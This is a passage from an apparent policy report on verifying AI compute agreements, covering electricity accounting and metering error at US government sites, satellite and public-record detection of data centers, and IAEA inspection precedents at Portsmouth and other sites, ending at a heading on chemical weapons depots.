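The Paducah uranium enrichment plant drew 3,000 megawatts at its peak and now draws about 10, according to the Department of Energy's *Paducah GDP Shutdown and Deactivation*. The Portsmouth enrichment plant's 1956 supply agreement called for 1,950 megawatts around the clock, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *Uranium Enrichment*. Fifteen utilities formed a company to supply that power from two new coal plants on the Ohio River.

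A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs 6.5 megawatts. That would have added about 0.2 percent to the Paducah plant's power consumption when it was enriching uranium at full capacity, but it would add more than 50 percent today. An undeclared cluster would therefore be hard to hide in the metered power use of a closed plant.

Much of the old electrical equipment inside the fence is also out of use. In early 2021 workers took the last of Paducah's four switchyards offline and moved the remaining load to a new Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) substation, according to the Department of Energy's *Downsizing 'Atomic City'* (2021). At Portsmouth, where two switchyards once provided up to 2,200 megawatts, the department decided in 2020 to bypass the old equipment and supply the site through smaller substations.

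Data center developers benefit mainly from what is left outside the fence: high-voltage lines, utility-owned substations and rights of way (strips of land where a utility may run its lines). Five 345-kilovolt lines still reached Portsmouth in 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Evaluation Checklist* (2020). An outside analyst can use such lines to put an upper limit on the power a site can draw from the grid, but not to tell how much it is drawing now.

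Idaho National Laboratory is a better example of a working site. Idaho Power, the local utility, publicly filed the laboratory's electricity contract with state regulators in its *Application* (2021). Under the contract's estimates, the laboratory would use 220,500 megawatt-hours in 2021, an average of 25 megawatts, with a peak of 44.4 megawatts. The peak would reach 91.6 megawatts by 2031.

| Site | Power | H100s it could run |
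|---|---|---|
| Paducah, peak enrichment | 3,000 MW | 2.3 million |
| Portsmouth, 1956 agreement | 1,950 MW | 1.5 million |
| Idaho, estimated peak in 2031 | 91.6 MW | 70,000 |
| Idaho, estimated peak in 2021 | 44.4 MW | 34,000 |
| Idaho, estimated average in 2021 | 25 MW | 19,000 |
| Paducah, cleanup in 2021 | 12 MW | 9,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, because it assumes that chips use all the electricity and leave none for anything else.

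A cluster of 5,000 H100s would raise Idaho National Laboratory's average power consumption by about a quarter. The utility would certainly notice, but an outsider who saw only the yearly total might not, because the laboratory's consumption was already expected to double within ten years. That growth would add 27 megawatts to its average load, enough for about 21,000 H100s. The growth probably has ordinary causes, such as new research facilities, but an inspector would want a list of them.

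A large new cluster running on grid power would probably appear in Idaho Power's records. Every May the Energy Department must give the utility a monthly forecast of its power demand for the next 16 months and a yearly one for the next ten years. It must normally request more power 18 months ahead, and it needs the utility's consent to add more than 15 megawatts in a year.

Military bases seem to publish such figures less often. A base using 50 megawatts, the example given earlier for backup power, would draw twice Idaho's 2021 average load. Adding 5,000 H100s would increase the base's load by 13 percent.

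### The energy balance

To find out whether any electricity is unaccounted for, inspectors can draw a line around the whole site and add up what crosses it. Over any period:

**G + I − E − S − L = A + O + U**

The left side is the electricity available for use on the site, and the right side is where it went. The table defines the terms and gives an example for one hour at the finished Paducah campus. The 12 megawatt-hours for cleanup are realistic, but the other figures are invented.

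| Term | Meaning | Example (MWh) | Who would probably hold the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, generation | Output of the site's power plants | 2,000 | NextEra, which will own the gas plant |
| I, imports | Power from the public grid | 12 | TVA for the cleanup site, local utilities for the campus |
| E, exports | Power sent to the grid | 100 | The utility at the grid connection |
| S, change in storage | Energy put into batteries minus energy taken out | 70 | NextEra |
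| L, losses | Electricity that turns to heat in lines, transformers and batteries | 32 | Nobody; engineers calculate it |
| A, declared AI load | Declared chips, their cooling and other data center equipment | 1,780 | Brookfield, and the utility that bills the campus |
| O, other load | Cleanup work, offices, lighting | 12 | TVA or the Energy Department |
| U, unexplained remainder | Whatever is left | 18 | Nobody |

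In this example, the left side comes to 1,810 megawatt-hours. The declared AI load and the cleanup account for 1,792 of them, leaving a gap of 18. The same gap every hour would be enough to power about 14,000 H100s.

The inspection boundary has to include both the campus and the old site because their power is expected to come from different suppliers. TVA supplies power for the cleanup of the old site, while the Department of Energy expects Big Rivers Electric and the Jackson Purchase cooperative to supply the campus. An inspector who saw only the campus's electricity bills would miss any chips running on TVA's power.

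Several of these meters belong to companies that trade with each other, which makes the readings more trustworthy. Neither a utility buying surplus power nor a data center has a commercial reason to pay for electricity it didn't receive. At the Kalinin site in Russia, by contrast, Rosatom owns both the nuclear power station and the data center, so there is no independent buyer. The station's four reactors produce about 4,000 megawatts. A 1 percent error in measuring their output would be 40 megawatts, or half the capacity of the data center's substation.

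Even a real gap between a site's total power use and its known loads would not prove that the site had undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously. They conclude that a utility could see such a load but could not identify it as AI from its size alone, because smelters, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. At a particular host site there are far fewer possible explanations, and inspectors can ask to see the equipment.

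Sudden changes in load might also help inspectors detect training, because thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together. Scher and Thiergart cite a Meta run in which a data center's demand jumped by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Idaho Power bills on half-hour averages, which would smooth out such jumps, so inspectors would need more frequent readings. Steady readings would not rule out training, however.

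### What a 1 percent error is worth

Suppose inspectors can account for a campus's electricity to within 1 percent, an illustrative figure. The amount of power they could miss grows with the campus. At a 1.8-gigawatt campus such as Paducah, 1 percent is 18 megawatts, enough to run about 14,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three weeks. At the 10-gigawatt campus planned in Ohio, it is 100 megawatts, enough for about 77,000 H100s, which could perform as many operations in less than four days.

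Better meters would reduce this problem but not solve it. The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it has the errors of both. Utilities commonly bill large customers with meters rated to 0.5 or 0.2 percent. With 0.5 percent meters, the generation in the Paducah example is uncertain by 10 megawatts and the AI load by about 9. If the errors are independent, the remainder is uncertain by the square root of 10² + 9², or about 13 megawatts, which is enough to power 10,000 H100s. With 0.2 percent meters, the uncertainty falls to about 5 megawatts, or 4,000 H100s.

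With very good meters, a verifier might barely be able to detect 5,000 undeclared H100s at Paducah. In Ohio, the same meters would leave about 28 megawatts uncertain, enough to power roughly 22,000 H100s. These figures are optimistic because they ignore errors in the losses, the batteries and the other loads.

If a meter always read slightly low, it would be better to count the chips once, record the remainder at that time, and watch for changes than to collect data for longer, which would not help much. An error that stayed the same from month to month would mostly cancel out, and a new load of 18 megawatts would appear as a step.

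Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, 18 megawatts would support about ten times as much computing after five years, so the same percentage error would matter much more by 2031, when Paducah is due to open.

A large declared campus therefore seems able to hide more power use than the older load around it can. This is clearly true at Paducah, where 18 megawatts is more than the whole cleanup uses. In Ohio, 1 percent of the campus's load would be more than Idaho National Laboratory's estimated peak load for 2031.

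On a busy base with a small campus, though, the older load could mask far more than the declared one, because inspectors may know exactly how much electricity a base uses but not what it is used for. If they couldn't enter secret buildings that consumed a fifth of a 50-megawatt base's power, 10 megawatts would be unexplained, however accurate the meters were. By the rough estimate made earlier, the Fort Bliss campus might be as small as 36 megawatts, and 1 percent of that would power only about 280 H100s.

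Inspectors also have more ways to follow up a discrepancy on a declared campus than inside a secret laboratory, where the host might refuse a visit. Each building planned in Ohio would have 472 megawatts of computing equipment. If every building had its own meter, a 1 percent error would be 4.7 megawatts, the power drawn by about 3,600 H100s, and an inspector who found a larger discrepancy would know which building to visit.

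### Power plants on the site

*On-site generation* means power plants on or beside the host site that can supply it without the electricity passing through the public grid's meters. A utility cannot report electricity supplied this way because it never handles it. Koopmanschap and Barten think power monitoring depends on the utility's cooperation and becomes much weaker when a site makes its own power.

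Paducah may be one of the easier cases for inspectors. NextEra will build a large gas plant there, but the Department of Energy describes the plant as connected to the grid, and a local cooperative will sell the campus its electricity. If all of the campus's electricity passes through the cooperative's meter, inspectors will have a second record of how much the campus uses.

The Savannah River plan pairs a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of dedicated generation. An analyst who assumed that all of this power went to chips would estimate 1.5 million H100s, twice as many as the data center is meant to hold. World Nuclear News reports that the project is also supposed to make more power available to the grid. The meter on those exports would be one of the most important on the site, because it would show how much of the power left the site. According to the Department of Energy, SB Energy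 has also promised to offer its spare generation in Ohio to the grid.

Because of the Army's 14-day backup rule, a power plant on an Army base must have a cable to the base as well as one to the data center. Inspectors would need to know how much power went through the cable to the base.

Batteries further complicate the accounting. NextEra plans up to 2.6 gigawatts of them at Paducah, more than the campus will draw. If they can run for four hours at full power, a common design, they would hold 10,400 megawatt-hours. If they started a month empty and ended it full, ignoring the change in stored energy would make the monthly average power wrong by about 14 megawatts. Over a year, the error would be about 1 megawatt.

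Losses inside the batteries don't shrink in this way. Large batteries return perhaps 85 percent of the energy put into them. If the Paducah batteries took in 10,400 megawatt-hours a day, they would lose 1,560 of them, an average of 65 megawatts. An error of two percentage points in the assumed efficiency would change the estimated loss by almost 9 megawatts, enough to power about 6,700 H100s. Inspectors would therefore want to measure the energy going into and out of the batteries rather than rely on the manufacturer's figures.

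Fuel records provide an independent check on generation. A gas plant that turns half its fuel's energy into electricity needs more than 300 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce 2,000 megawatts. The pipeline company measures this gas to bill for it. If the plant's owner reported 2,000 megawatts but the pipeline delivered enough gas for 2,100, inspectors could ask about the difference.

The check is coarse, because a plant's efficiency changes with the weather, its age and how hard it is running. If inspectors assumed an efficiency of 50 percent when it was really 51, they would underestimate the output by 40 megawatts, enough for about 31,000 H100s. Inspectors could use gas bills to detect an unreported 100-megawatt generator, but they would still need meters on the known generators.

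Small amounts of diesel are easier to track because the fuel usually arrives by road. Running 5,000 H100s on diesel generators would take around 11,000 gallons a day, somewhat more than a full tanker truck holds. A base also keeps fuel for vehicles and emergencies, so inspectors would have to compare deliveries with the level in the tanks.

Nuclear power would remove most of this evidence. The Army plans to put microreactors (small, factory-built reactors) on some of its bases. A reactor producing 10 megawatts of electricity could run about 7,700 H100s while splitting only about 11 kilograms of uranium a year. It might go years without new fuel, so inspectors would have to measure its output directly. At Savannah River, inspectors would lose the fuel check partway through the project if nuclear power replaced gas as planned.

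Military reactors can also be much larger. Scher and Thiergart note that those on some aircraft carriers can generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state might therefore be able to produce a lot of power covertly, which is one reason not to rely on grid records alone.

### Separate meters

The best way to keep AI and other loads apart is to give the AI buildings their own supply. A dedicated line would run from a known substation to those buildings only, with a meter where the line begins, one at each building and, ideally, more on the rows of servers inside. The building readings should add up to the main reading after a small allowance for losses.

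Both sides would test and seal the meters before relying on them. They could record readings every few seconds and sign them with a cryptographic key, so that any later change to the record could be detected. Inspectors would need to either disconnect and seal any other cables that could feed the buildings or put meters on them. At an Army base, the emergency cable between the plant and the base would need a meter that measured power flow in both directions.

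Inspectors would also need access to the meters. At Idaho National Laboratory, the utility's contract lets its staff enter to read them, but also lets military or other government authorities restrict that access as they see fit. A verification agreement would need a firmer guarantee of access, or the meters could be placed outside the fence.

Another gap in the Idaho contract is that it allows the Energy Department to pass electricity on to other organizations at the laboratory and charge them for it. The utility would count a data center supplied this way in the department's total and have no separate figure for it. Under the department's newer offer of Idaho land, developers must secure their own utility agreements for new generation and storage, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE seeks data center proposals for Idaho National Lab* (2025). This makes a separate account more likely.

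At Portsmouth the loads will probably be largely separate. The design that the Department of Energy approved in 2020 supplies the old site through two substations, one with two circuits of 40 megavolt-amperes each and the other with two of 70. Since a megavolt-ampere is at most one megawatt of usable power, the old site could draw no more than about 220 megawatts through this equipment. That is still enough for about 169,000 H100s, so inspectors would want readings of the power actually drawn as well as the limit.

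The host might object to sharing power readings because the same substations supply Centrus's centrifuges, and detailed readings from a centrifuge plant could help a rival estimate how much uranium it enriches. One compromise would be to report a daily total for the whole old site, which would show a sudden 20-megawatt rise in consumption but reveal less about any one building.

Separate supplies would also make it easier to confirm that chips were off. If an agreement required a building to stop work, a reading close to zero on its only power line would be much more convincing than a small drop in a whole base's consumption. Scher and Thiergart think power readings could probably verify a shutdown, provided inspectors also knew about any generators on the site, including backups.

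### The case against mixed buildings

A separate meter for a building helps only if inspectors know what should be inside. Scher and Thiergart describe *power accounting*, in which a verifier works out how much electricity the declared chips should use and compares that with the meter reading. They warn that this is difficult when a data center mixes AI chips with other computers, or older chips with newer ones.

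A building might draw 100 megawatts, 60 for declared AI chips and 40 for ordinary servers that handle payroll, websites and storage. The power use of the ordinary servers depends on how busy they are. If inspectors could estimate it only to within 10 percent, they would be uncertain about 4 megawatts, enough to run about 3,100 H100s. A perfect meter on the building's incoming supply would not reduce that uncertainty, because it would measure only the total, which is already known.

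Mixing old and new AI chips causes a similar problem, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt. Even an exact power reading for the building would not show how much went to each kind.

Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI and other important computing in the same data center, mainly because an agreement might require a state to cut the power to its AI chips, and that should not also take down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. In a shared data center, an operator could unplug only the AI servers, but inspectors would probably need cameras or a visit to confirm it.

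The rule would be easy to follow at a campus that nobody has built yet. OpenAI is due to be the only tenant in Ohio, so the buildings there may comply without a change of plan. The Army could follow the rule at Fort Bliss and Dugway by keeping its own ordinary servers out of the commercial halls. A separate hall for secret AI work would still need a meter and a way to check its chips.

The rule would be much harder to apply at the weapons laboratories. El Capitan can use the same chips for simulations and for AI, so there are no separate AI servers to move or put on another meter. An agreement could count all of El Capitan's chips as AI chips, but inspectors would still need logs or other evidence of how the laboratory had used them.

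## What satellites and public records show

A foreign government can buy satellite pictures and read public records without the host's permission, whereas inspectors need that permission to read a power meter. Together, the pictures and records can reveal a lot about a large data center, even one on a military base.

### What a data center looks like from above

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Most AI data centers do this with large cooling machines on the roof or just outside the walls. A fence hides these from the road but not from a satellite, and the operator can't easily cover them because they need a lot of moving air.

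The research group Epoch AI maps data centers from satellite pictures and documents. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top. The second is rows of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the building. The third is a substation, which in the United States is usually an open gray slab with electrical equipment on it. In China, a building often covers the substation, but cables still come out of the building.

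The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to avoid some mistakes in identifying equipment and buildings. Backup generators have no fans, so an analyst can tell them from cooling units. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks. A huge building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimeters, but counting the fans on a small cooling unit requires sharper images. A new image that sharp can cost several thousand dollars, which a government can easily afford.

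Analysts learn most while a data center is under construction. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and install the cooling equipment and substations near the end. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computers the building will hold. A government that starts watching late can use the free archive from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which goes back to 2015. Its 10-meter pixels are sharp enough to show when workers cleared the land.

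Satellite pictures can contradict an official account. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that a picture taken 18 days before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. If a state said that a new building on a base was still an empty shell, foreign analysts could at least check whether it had cooling units and a substation.

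Aerial and satellite images can also show how many generators a site has. In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. The federation says xAI's permits allowed 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

### Finding a site nobody has announced

Checking a known site is much easier than finding an unknown one. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite picture shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

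Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size, so the perfect score is hard to judge. If the sample had 20 large data centers, a program that misses one in seven on average would still find all 20 about 5 percent of the time. They also warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single study. The study shows that detection is possible at that size, but smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

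The sample in Clymer's test had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, the size that would start to worry a verifier, needs 6.5 megawatts, so the test gives no direct evidence about clusters of that size.

Cooling equipment probably explains why small sites are harder to find. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip, a little lower than the 1.3 kilowatts used elsewhere.

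| H100-equivalents | Power | What the cooling looks like from outside | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building this small | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 8 years |

A data center with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building this small would stand out. It would stand out less at a national laboratory or a busy base, where a reactor, test facility or heating plant might also need cooling towers.

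Newer software does not yet solve the problem. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on free satellite pictures with 10-meter pixels. Data centers were among the easier things to identify, with an F1 score of 77.6 percent. (F1 combines the share of real data centers that a model identifies with the share of its data center identifications that are right.) Many kinds of power facility scored only 27.5 to 46.2 percent. Every picture was centered on a known piece of infrastructure, so the models only had to decide which kind it was.

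Searching a whole country for data centers would be much harder. If a program checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to examine. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without some idea of where to look, because the buildings may look too generic.

Governments already know where most of each other's major bases and nuclear sites are, and analysts could check satellite images of each one every month. For that reason, a state that wanted to hide a cluster could put it in an ordinary industrial park instead.

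Clymer's sample also provides little evidence about deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a cluster of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate a rough upper limit on the number of AI chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made to a company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million. This limit is very loose, because a million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of power.

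Because of these gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that satellite and infrared images would be most useful alongside inspections of suspect sites. According to Scher and Thiergart, intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, so analysts could also look for signs of digging.

### Estimating how many chips a site has

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In late November the database listed 96 data centers with 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. It had started a year earlier with 13 sites, all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

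Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, so the missing half is not necessarily hidden. It acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. It finds most of its sites through news, company announcements and other databases. For example, after press reports placed new Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized Amazon's usual building design.

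To estimate a site's computing power, analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of products estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, and analysts use that to calculate the power available for computers. They divide this power by the amount that each chip and its share of the server need. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from the owner's recent purchases.

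One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, had seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. A model put the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts could have between 71 and 140 megawatts, enough for 55,000 to 108,000 H100s. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

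Even an exact power figure would leave the amount of computing uncertain. Epoch AI's list includes an Amazon site in Indiana with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 36 percent more computing capacity on 9 percent less electricity because its chips are more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that computing capacity there will rise about 4.5 times by the third quarter of 2028, while electrical power rises by two-thirds. Replacing old chips with new ones might not change anything a satellite could see.

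The method also works in China, though there are fewer documents to check the results against. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents. The nuclear weapons academy in Mianyang would be a harder test, because Horinger is a commercial site that Huawei has little reason to hide.

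### The paper trail of a leased campus

When private companies build on government land, the first public record is often the solicitation. It gives the location of the land and sometimes a minimum amount of power, but it can't identify the developer, tenant or chips because nobody has chosen them yet. At Paducah, the solicitation came eight months before the Energy Department named the companies, which gave foreign analysts plenty of time to collect pictures of the empty site.

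Portsmouth had no such competition, but developers there still have to file for permits. In June 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reported on a state application, filed three weeks earlier, to build on private land. OpenAI did not appear publicly as the tenant until August 17, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The permit files therefore showed the location of much of the campus more than two months before the tenant was publicly known.

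The table compares three sets of records for the Ohio campus.

| Record | Place | Power | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal permitting dashboard | Two buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land | Not given | Federal review due to finish January 29, 2027 |
| SB Energy's notice to the Permitting Council | Map coordinates and about 2,700 acres of private land | 10 GW | Army Corps application made May 27, 2026 |
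| State environmental filings | Six buildings near Bobo Road and another computing site on Dutch Run Road | Gas plant of up to 1.77 GW | September and October 2026 |

The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) and SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center* notice give different areas, probably because they cover different parts of the project. Salley found records of six buildings and plans for a 33-mile gas pipeline in the state files, while the company's securities filing lists 17 buildings. An analyst who relied on only one of these records could be wrong about the size of the campus by a factor of eight.

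None of the three states the number or type of chips, or what they will run. The most detailed federal documents are not online either. The Permitting Dashboard's *FAST-41 Postings by Agencies for PORTS Technology Campus* tells readers to call or email the Army Corps of Engineers' Huntington office for the application.

Air permits are among the most useful records because backup generators and gas plants both need them. Epoch AI finds that permit applications often contain blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. The total capacity of the backup generators often matches the data center's peak demand, though less so at the largest new sites.

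Emissions give another rough check on power. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reports that the first phase, with a 1.7-gigawatt gas plant, could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Burning enough gas to emit that much would release about 45 million megawatt-hours of heat. If the plant turned half the heat into electricity, its average output would be about 2.6 gigawatts, so an analyst with only the emissions figure might overestimate the plant's capacity by half. The plant is probably less efficient than that, or the applicant assumed worst-case emissions.

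Water permits are better evidence of where a site is than of how much computing power it will have. The Ohio project would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to Salley (2026), in *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*, and regulators need to know where each one is. Water use could indicate computing power at a site that cools its chips by evaporation, but it will not in Ohio, because OpenAI expects the campus to use about as much water as an office building once workers have filled the cooling system.

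The water files also show that Ohio's environmental agency worried that pumping near the campus could draw polluted groundwater off the old plant's land. Salley (2026) reported in *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’* that, days later, the Energy Department told the developer that the department's air monitors and six of its groundwater wells now stood on the developer's property and needed the developer's permission to stay. A verification agreement would have to protect inspectors' meters and cameras if the land they stand on changes owners in this way.

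The Kentucky Public Service Commission's review of the electricity contract may become the best public record of power at the Paducah site. Contracts with very large customers normally set a maximum load and a schedule for reaching it. But utilities can ask the commission to keep parts of a filing confidential. The contract also might not name the company that uses the chips, because the customer will presumably be Brookfield, the developer.

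### What a restricted site takes away

Satellites can photograph a data center's roof whether or not the building is on a restricted site, but other evidence may be unavailable there. Journalists and neighbors can photograph an ordinary data center from the road. At a large base, the nearest public road may be miles away, and photographing the base may be illegal.

Restrictions on drone flights also limit what outsiders can observe at some of these sites. Epoch AI sometimes uses ordinary and thermal drone video to tell whether a data center is running and what kind of cooling it has. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration restricted drone flights over many military bases and seven Energy Department sites, including those in Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, but not Portsmouth or Paducah. The chartered plane that photographed the turbines in Memphis would have needed permission to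 fly over Dugway, where the military controls the airspace.

Thermal satellites can replace some drone imaging. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, whose thermal images have a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. That is probably sharp enough to show a warm roof or a busy row of cooling units, but a drone can get much closer. The US government can order American satellite companies to limit their images for national security reasons, but it can't order Chinese or European companies to do so.

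Workers are another source of information. Thousands of people without clearances will help build the Ohio campus, and some will talk to reporters or post photographs. On a classified project, by contrast, most people who know what is inside have clearances and could go to prison for describing it.

Local planning files, such as rezoning applications and records of public hearings, are often missing too, because towns generally cannot apply their zoning rules to federal land. State air and water rules usually still apply, and federal law makes most emissions data public even when a company considers them confidential. A gas plant on a base would therefore probably leave more public records than the data center it supplied.

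Anyone, including a foreign citizen, can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified information, trade secrets and anything that another law protects. Such laws cover Restricted Data, some unclassified details of nuclear security, sensitive information about military infrastructure, and engineering details of the power grid. A foreign analyst might get a site map with the cables and cooling pipes, the most useful parts for estimating how many chips the site holds, blacked out.

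A president can exempt a federal facility from environmental rules that would require it to disclose classified information. Bill Clinton did this in 1995 for the Air Force's secret base at Groom Lake, Nevada, after former workers sued over the burning of hazardous waste there, and later presidents kept renewing the exemption. A private tenant in Ohio could not count on such an exemption, but the government might seek one for its own classified computing center.

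### Existence, quantity and use

Each 472-megawatt building planned in Ohio would be almost 50 times the size at which Clymer's classifier succeeded. A fence could not hide such a building from other governments. They would be far less likely to notice 5,000 H100s in an old laboratory building that already had its own substation and cooling towers.

For a large site, outside estimates are accurate enough to expose a declaration that is far off. If a state declared 50,000 H100s in a data center whose cooling suggested 200,000, other governments would have strong grounds to ask for an explanation. A declaration of 180,000 would be well within the estimate's normal error.

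An outside observer cannot see whether a data center's chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and its cooling units would look the same from orbit in either case. Scher and Thiergart think infrared pictures could show that a data center is in use, because its temperature changes little over the day, but they doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other kinds. Epoch AI estimates the Omaha site's power and lists its likely chips, but still marks its user as "speculative".

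## How international inspectors have worked inside secret sites

A verifier who needs to know what a site's chips are doing will probably have to send someone inside. Foreign inspectors have worked at or beside at least six of the places where the United States has since offered land for data centers or their power plants. They checked surplus nuclear material at Oak Ridge, Portsmouth and Savannah River. They also checked that the Army was destroying its chemical weapons at Blue Grass, Pine Bluff and Tooele.

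### Surplus uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The United States has no duty to admit IAEA inspectors, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to admit them anyway, except to weapons work. The offer was meant to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage, and it helped persuade Germany and Japan to accept the treaty, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

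The offer became a formal agreement in 1980. The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, leaving off any site with direct national security significance, and the agency chooses which to inspect. In 2017 the list had about 300 entries, and the IAEA had made more than 700 inspections at about 20 of them, according to White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*.

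In 1994 the Energy Department began to open storage vaults to IAEA inspectors. The vaults held uranium and plutonium it no longer needed for weapons. One was at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that makes uranium parts for warheads. The IAEA last inspected it on April 15, 2009, and the United States took the vault off the list of sites open to inspection the following year. Y-12 was still a working weapons plant, so inspectors visited the vault while secret work went on around it.

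At Savannah River, the IAEA inspects K-Area, a former plutonium production reactor that now stores surplus plutonium. Some of the material came from Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant near Denver. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's undated page *IAEA Safeguards* lists K-Area as the only American facility under IAEA inspection. Foreign inspectors may therefore still regularly visit Savannah River, where Amentum plans a 1-gigawatt data center.

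International inspectors' visits to Oak Ridge National Laboratory had become routine by 2017. Each month the American mission in Vienna sent the laboratory the dates and the inspectors' names. Laboratory staff then confirmed that the government had approved each inspector and that the background checks were current, to prevent delays at the gate. An AI agreement could easily adopt this step, because most of the delay for a foreign visitor comes from checks that officials can do in advance.

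Portsmouth is the most useful precedent for AI because the inspectors there had to check a continuous process as well as a stock of material. The plant was diluting 13.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons, to a level suitable for power reactors. Inspections began on December 1, 1997, the day the Department of Energy announced them in *International Agency Inspects U.S. Uranium Facility; Marks Nuclear Nonproliferation Milestone* (1997). By then only 3.7 tonnes were left to dilute, so the inspectors could not observe the dilution of the other 9.5 tonnes.

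Workers fed the uranium into the plant from cylinders at nine stations. Whenever they connected or disconnected a cylinder, a supervisor recorded its number, its weight and the time, and copied the record to a computer inside a sealed metal case. Aronson and Gordon explain in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (2000) that the plant's staff could add data to this computer but not alter what was already there. Inspectors arrived at random times, including nights and holidays, and compared the record with the cylinders in the room. They expected to get in within about an hour on a working day and three hours at other times.

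The operator had to commit to a statement before knowing whether inspectors would check it. It also had to leave each cylinder connected for an agreed minimum time, so that inspectors who came could still check it. Scales under the cylinders sent readings to the IAEA every ten seconds, and two cameras monitored the room. Inspectors also sealed 30 closed valves so that the uranium could flow only to the point where the plant diluted it.

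On each visit, inspectors could have four of the nine cylinders weighed again on a separate scale. If one cylinder had a false weight, they had a 44 percent chance of picking it. If the plant had always cheated this way, inspectors would have had about a 95 percent chance of catching it within five visits, even without the cameras and the other scales.

The inspectors wanted to measure enrichment through the walls of the pipes, but their detector could not operate at the temperatures there, which reached 85 degrees Celsius. They took gas samples from near the blending point and sent them to Vienna for analysis. None of these checks required anyone to look inside the enrichment equipment, where the plant's main technical secrets were.

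### Chemical weapons depots

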